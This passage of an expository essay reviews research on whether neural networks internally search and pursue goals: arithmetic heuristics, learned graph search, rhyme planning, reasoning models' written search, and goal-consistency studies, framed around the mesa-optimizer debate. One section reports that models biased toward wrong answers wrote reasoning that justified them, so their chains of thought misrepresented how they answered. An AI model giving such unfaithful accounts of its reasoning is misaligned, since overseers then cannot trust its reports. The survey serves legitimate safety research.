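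Their main example is 226 − 68, which the model Llama3-8B correctly answers with 158. One of its neurons responds strongly to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer. But if one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours 140 to 160, only 158 fits all three. The rules raise scores instead of ruling numbers out, so the model answers correctly if the right number gets the highest total score.

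For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these 3,200 neurons to a recognizable rule. To test a rule's effect, they set all its neurons to zero and gave the model 100 problems that the rule applied to and 100 that it didn't, all of which the model had previously solved. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on the problems that the rule applied to, and by less on the others. The model still solved most of the problems that the rule applied to because several rules support each answer. When the researchers removed neurons belonging to many of the rules that applied to one problem, accuracy fell much further. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero.

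About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a result of 1,000 or less, far too many for each to have its own neuron, so the model hasn't simply memorized the answers. In saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, the rules appeared early and built up gradually, rather than replacing an earlier, tidier method.

This is close to what Shah expected, and it counts against a strong preference for short programs, at least in networks without loops. It is weaker evidence about search, because adding two numbers doesn't require comparing plans. The models also received 226 as one token instead of three digits, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in school hard to apply. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

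Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They split its activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. For 36 + 59, some features estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one.

### Teaching small transformers to search

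A task designed to teach a network to search might succeed even if ordinary text doesn't. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points, with a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a route to the goal. The difficulty depends on the *lookahead*, roughly how many steps ahead one must look to tell the right branch from a wrong one.

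The result depended on the training examples. In random graphs, the lookahead is usually only one or two steps, and a network trained on such graphs did badly when it needed to look further. The researchers then produced graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer network trained on these graphs learned the task almost perfectly. One trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

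To find out how the network did this, Saparov and colleagues traced which information its attention layers combined. For each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. If 3 is in the set for point 1, and 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for point 1. The reach of each set can double at every layer, from one step to two, four and eight. The network does this for all points at the same time.

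This method avoids much of the computation that Vendrov had in mind when he argued that search is wasteful for a network. A search through complete routes has to consider every route, whereas this network keeps one set for each point. Thirteen diamond-shaped detours in a row contain 8,192 routes but only 40 points. This saving depends on the graph being small enough to list, and a chess game has too many possible positions for that.

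The network nearly meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since it in effect picks a next step from which it can reach the goal. Its goal is easy to change, but only because the user supplies it in the input. The experiment does not test whether a network would acquire a goal of its own.

As the graphs grew, the share of training runs in which a network of fixed size learned to search fell towards zero, and making the network larger didn't clearly help. Letting the network write out the steps of a search reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not give future transformers robust search. This is a large extrapolation from such small networks, and they allowed that much larger models, a gradual increase in difficulty or looped designs might do better.

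Later work supports the idea that a network can carry out a short search in a single run. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to plan three steps ahead for most branch counts, but their skill fell to about zero as the depth or the number of branches increased. In many of the errors, the network found the correct branch but failed to complete all the steps.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) adds a mathematical result. It describes a transformer with k layers that can look ahead

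1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which is nine steps for six layers and 33 for eight. It also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution from suitable worked examples. Gradient descent can therefore reach a search algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues had been unsure about. But "suitable" is an important condition, because researchers chose these examples to teach search, and ordinary text offers many shortcuts.

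### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model had candidate rhymes before it began the line, rather than improvising most of it and looking for a rhyme at the end.

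They then edited these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was a powerful habit. When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, adding a feature for one of two words made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the edit worked only at the line break. It also changed the middle of the line, which suggests that the model was writing towards the chosen word.

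Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme, then took the difference between the two averages. They added a multiple of this difference to the activations for a new first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with one ending in "true joy will sing". After the researchers pushed it towards the rhyme in "light", it ended the second line with "bathed in a golden light".

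Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. Every model filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line tended to lead up to the rhyme. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even those with 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and reached a more cautious conclusion. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a later word and to prepare for that word. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an".

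The largest of the five models examined closely, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, usually chose correctly between "a" and "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, removing the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely. In medium-sized models that failed, multiplying the strength of those features by five made the correct article much more likely. So the models can prepare for the word after the next one.

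Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to complete than the original words did. In most cases, they traced a simpler process, in which the model retrieves the first line's sound near the end of the second line and finds a word that fits. For a few couplets, the model had features for a specific upcoming word, which seemed to prepare for a short phrase such as "in the night".

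Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. They trained probes on models from three families and found that the larger models' activations at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In the other models, it had almost no effect, but making the replacement at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme.

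If a model looks back at the rhyme word in the first line whenever it needs the rhyme, editing that word will change what it writes, whether or not it has chosen its own rhyme word in advance. Much of the steering that Maar and colleagues did could work this way. Their test with the missing word is better evidence of preparation, but a model can write a line that leads up to a rhyme without settling on a particular word at the start. The results for Claude and Gemma are the clearest evidence that a model chooses a word at the line break. The other results support the weaker claim that models can use an expected rhyme or word to guide what they write before it.

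Even the clearest case may not be a search guided by a stored objective. Claude's network had two candidate words active at once, much as Leela can represent two lines of play, but the researchers didn't identify a separate score for how good each resulting line of verse would be. Features for the sound "it" activate features for words with that sound, and features for carrots could favour "rabbit" over "habit". Associations like these can produce a choice without an evaluation step.

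Researchers can easily replace the planned word, but it is more like a destination than an objective. If they change it to "green", the model writes a line that leads to "green", just as editing the cheese channels in the maze network sent the mouse somewhere else. The change doesn't remove whatever makes the model try to write sensible rhyming verse. Someone who found the planned word could predict how the line would probably end, but not what the model would do with a different request.

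### Search in written reasoning

*Reasoning models*, which became prominent with OpenAI's o-series in late 2024, changed the question of whether trained networks search for plans. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. The chains of thought often contain *backtracking*, which *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as abandoning or correcting an earlier idea and adopting a new one. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) gives "Wait, that's wrong" as a typical sign of backtracking.

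For example, suppose the task is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once. A model might write that 13 + 10 is 23 and 9 − 4 is 5, calculate that adding or subtracting these gives 28 or 18, and start again. It might then try 13 − 9 and 10 − 4, which are 4 and 6, and multiply them to get 24. Each run of the network only has to suggest a plausible next step or do a small calculation, and heuristics may be enough for that. The text stores the target, the attempts and the results. The model and its text together meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, even if no single run compares plans.

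Programmers can also organize such a search themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates one method, *Tree-of-Thoughts*, with the same four numbers. At each stage, a program has the model propose three next steps and rate each result as sure, maybe or impossible. The program then drops the unpromising ones. This resembles AlphaZero's hand-written search.

Other developers have trained models to carry out the search in a single text. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes several examples. Stream of Search writes out the steps of standard search algorithms as training text, and Searchformer learns from the records of a planning program. Training on such records is a form of amortization, but the network learns to reproduce the search process as well as its results.

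In an online discussion of retargetable search, someone cited Shah for the view that networks probably wouldn't contain the kind of search in the mesa-optimizer story, because heuristics use computation more efficiently and training selects for efficiency. In December 2024, another participant replied that this claim now looked ironic, because OpenAI's o-series reasoning models seemed to rely on search both in training and in use, and many machine learning researchers were enthusiastic about it.

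The original claims were about the network's internals, so a model that searches in the text it writes doesn't contradict them. Shah had expected the best chess player to be a network with a small search on top. A reasoning model is fairly close to that, except that the network writes the search itself. Vendrov's argument covered only a single run of the network, and a reasoning model may run its network thousands of times before it answers. If search is a poor use of a single run, that is a reason to search across many runs instead.

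The criticism fairly applies to anyone who had concluded that capable AI systems wouldn't search at all. Developers found the extra computation worthwhile, at least on problems where a model can check its answers. Whether a system searches in its activations or in writing also matters less for risk than for the original dispute, because a harmful plan does the same harm either way if the system carries it out.

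Another participant thought the critic had confused two kinds of search. In written reasoning, a model often generates attempts and discards the bad ones, while Wentworth had expected networks to use constraints to narrow the options from the start. By this account, machine learning researchers now favoured the less efficient kind. The distinction is useful, but a written chain of thought can contain both kinds. A model trying to make 24 can try sums at random, or it can first notice that 4 × 6 is 24 and then look for ways to make 4 and 6.

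Written search makes one part of the doubters' question easier, because the objective of the search is easy to read and change. If a user asks for 25 instead of 24, the same model will search for 25. But training still determines which attempts the model proposes and when it gives up. A model could therefore have the same fault as the fourth maze program, whose score was correct but whose proposals all led to the wrong place.

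The text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite research in which people biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. In those cases the model seems to have chosen the answer before writing the reasoning, much as Claude chose "rabbit" before writing the line. An inspector who read only the text would see a search, but that search would have had little effect on the answer.

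Some models carry out their extra reasoning steps without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a transformer that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden activations. They decoded which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured at each step. It first spread its probability over several answers, then moved towards one, and then either kept that answer or changed it. It changed its answer in 32 percent of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34 percent higher than in the rest. Replacing the wrong answers with implausible ones shortened the period of exploration by 54 percent.

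This is closer to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described, and, as they predicted, it occurs in a design that can keep computing. But the question supplies the candidates, and the model could be gathering evidence for each one without using an explicit score to compare them. The higher accuracy also does not show that changing answers helped.

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports that when a model searches for concepts, its activations differ between continuing with related ideas and switching to a new group. A person listing animals might similarly name several pets before moving on to farm animals. The difference in activations could help researchers locate a search, but it doesn't show what the search is for.

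### Whether models pursue stable goals

A system can search without pursuing the same goal from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far AI errors are consistent. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high bias and no variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when all of it comes from variance.

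The measure is easy to misread because it is a proportion. In the invented example below, the larger model is better in both respects, but its error-incoherence is much higher.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total error | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

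Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though the trend toward greater incoherence was noisy. Averaging several attempts made errors more coherent, because variance is divided by the number of attempts while bias stays the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging four attempts reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. A model usually can't average attempts when its actions have lasting effects.

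In one experiment that addressed mesa-optimization directly, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network continue from its own steps. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which the researchers took to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But the networks were copying steps, so they may have learned a rule for the next step without representing the function being minimized.

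Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This fits Shah's doubt that a trained network would have one clean objective, but the evidence is indirect. A wrong answer to a science question is usually a mistake, and inconsistent mistakes don't show that a model has no stable goals. The researchers chose tasks with well-defined correct answers so they could calculate bias, and left the detection of hidden goals to other work. They also warned that when developers train for the wrong objective, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The three commercial models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for their successors.

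Studies that give models a goal, or let them choose one, address the question more directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model in a grid and told it to reach a particular square. The agent performed well when the researchers transformed the grid without making it harder, and when the agent had to achieve something else on the way. But objects that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task affected its behaviour, much as the corner distracted the maze-solving mouse.

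In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate copies of the same model behaved much alike. A model can select goals consistently and still make inconsistent mistakes on hard questions, so this result need not contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*. The similarity between copies is also weak evidence of a stored objective, because copies of one network would share its heuristics too.
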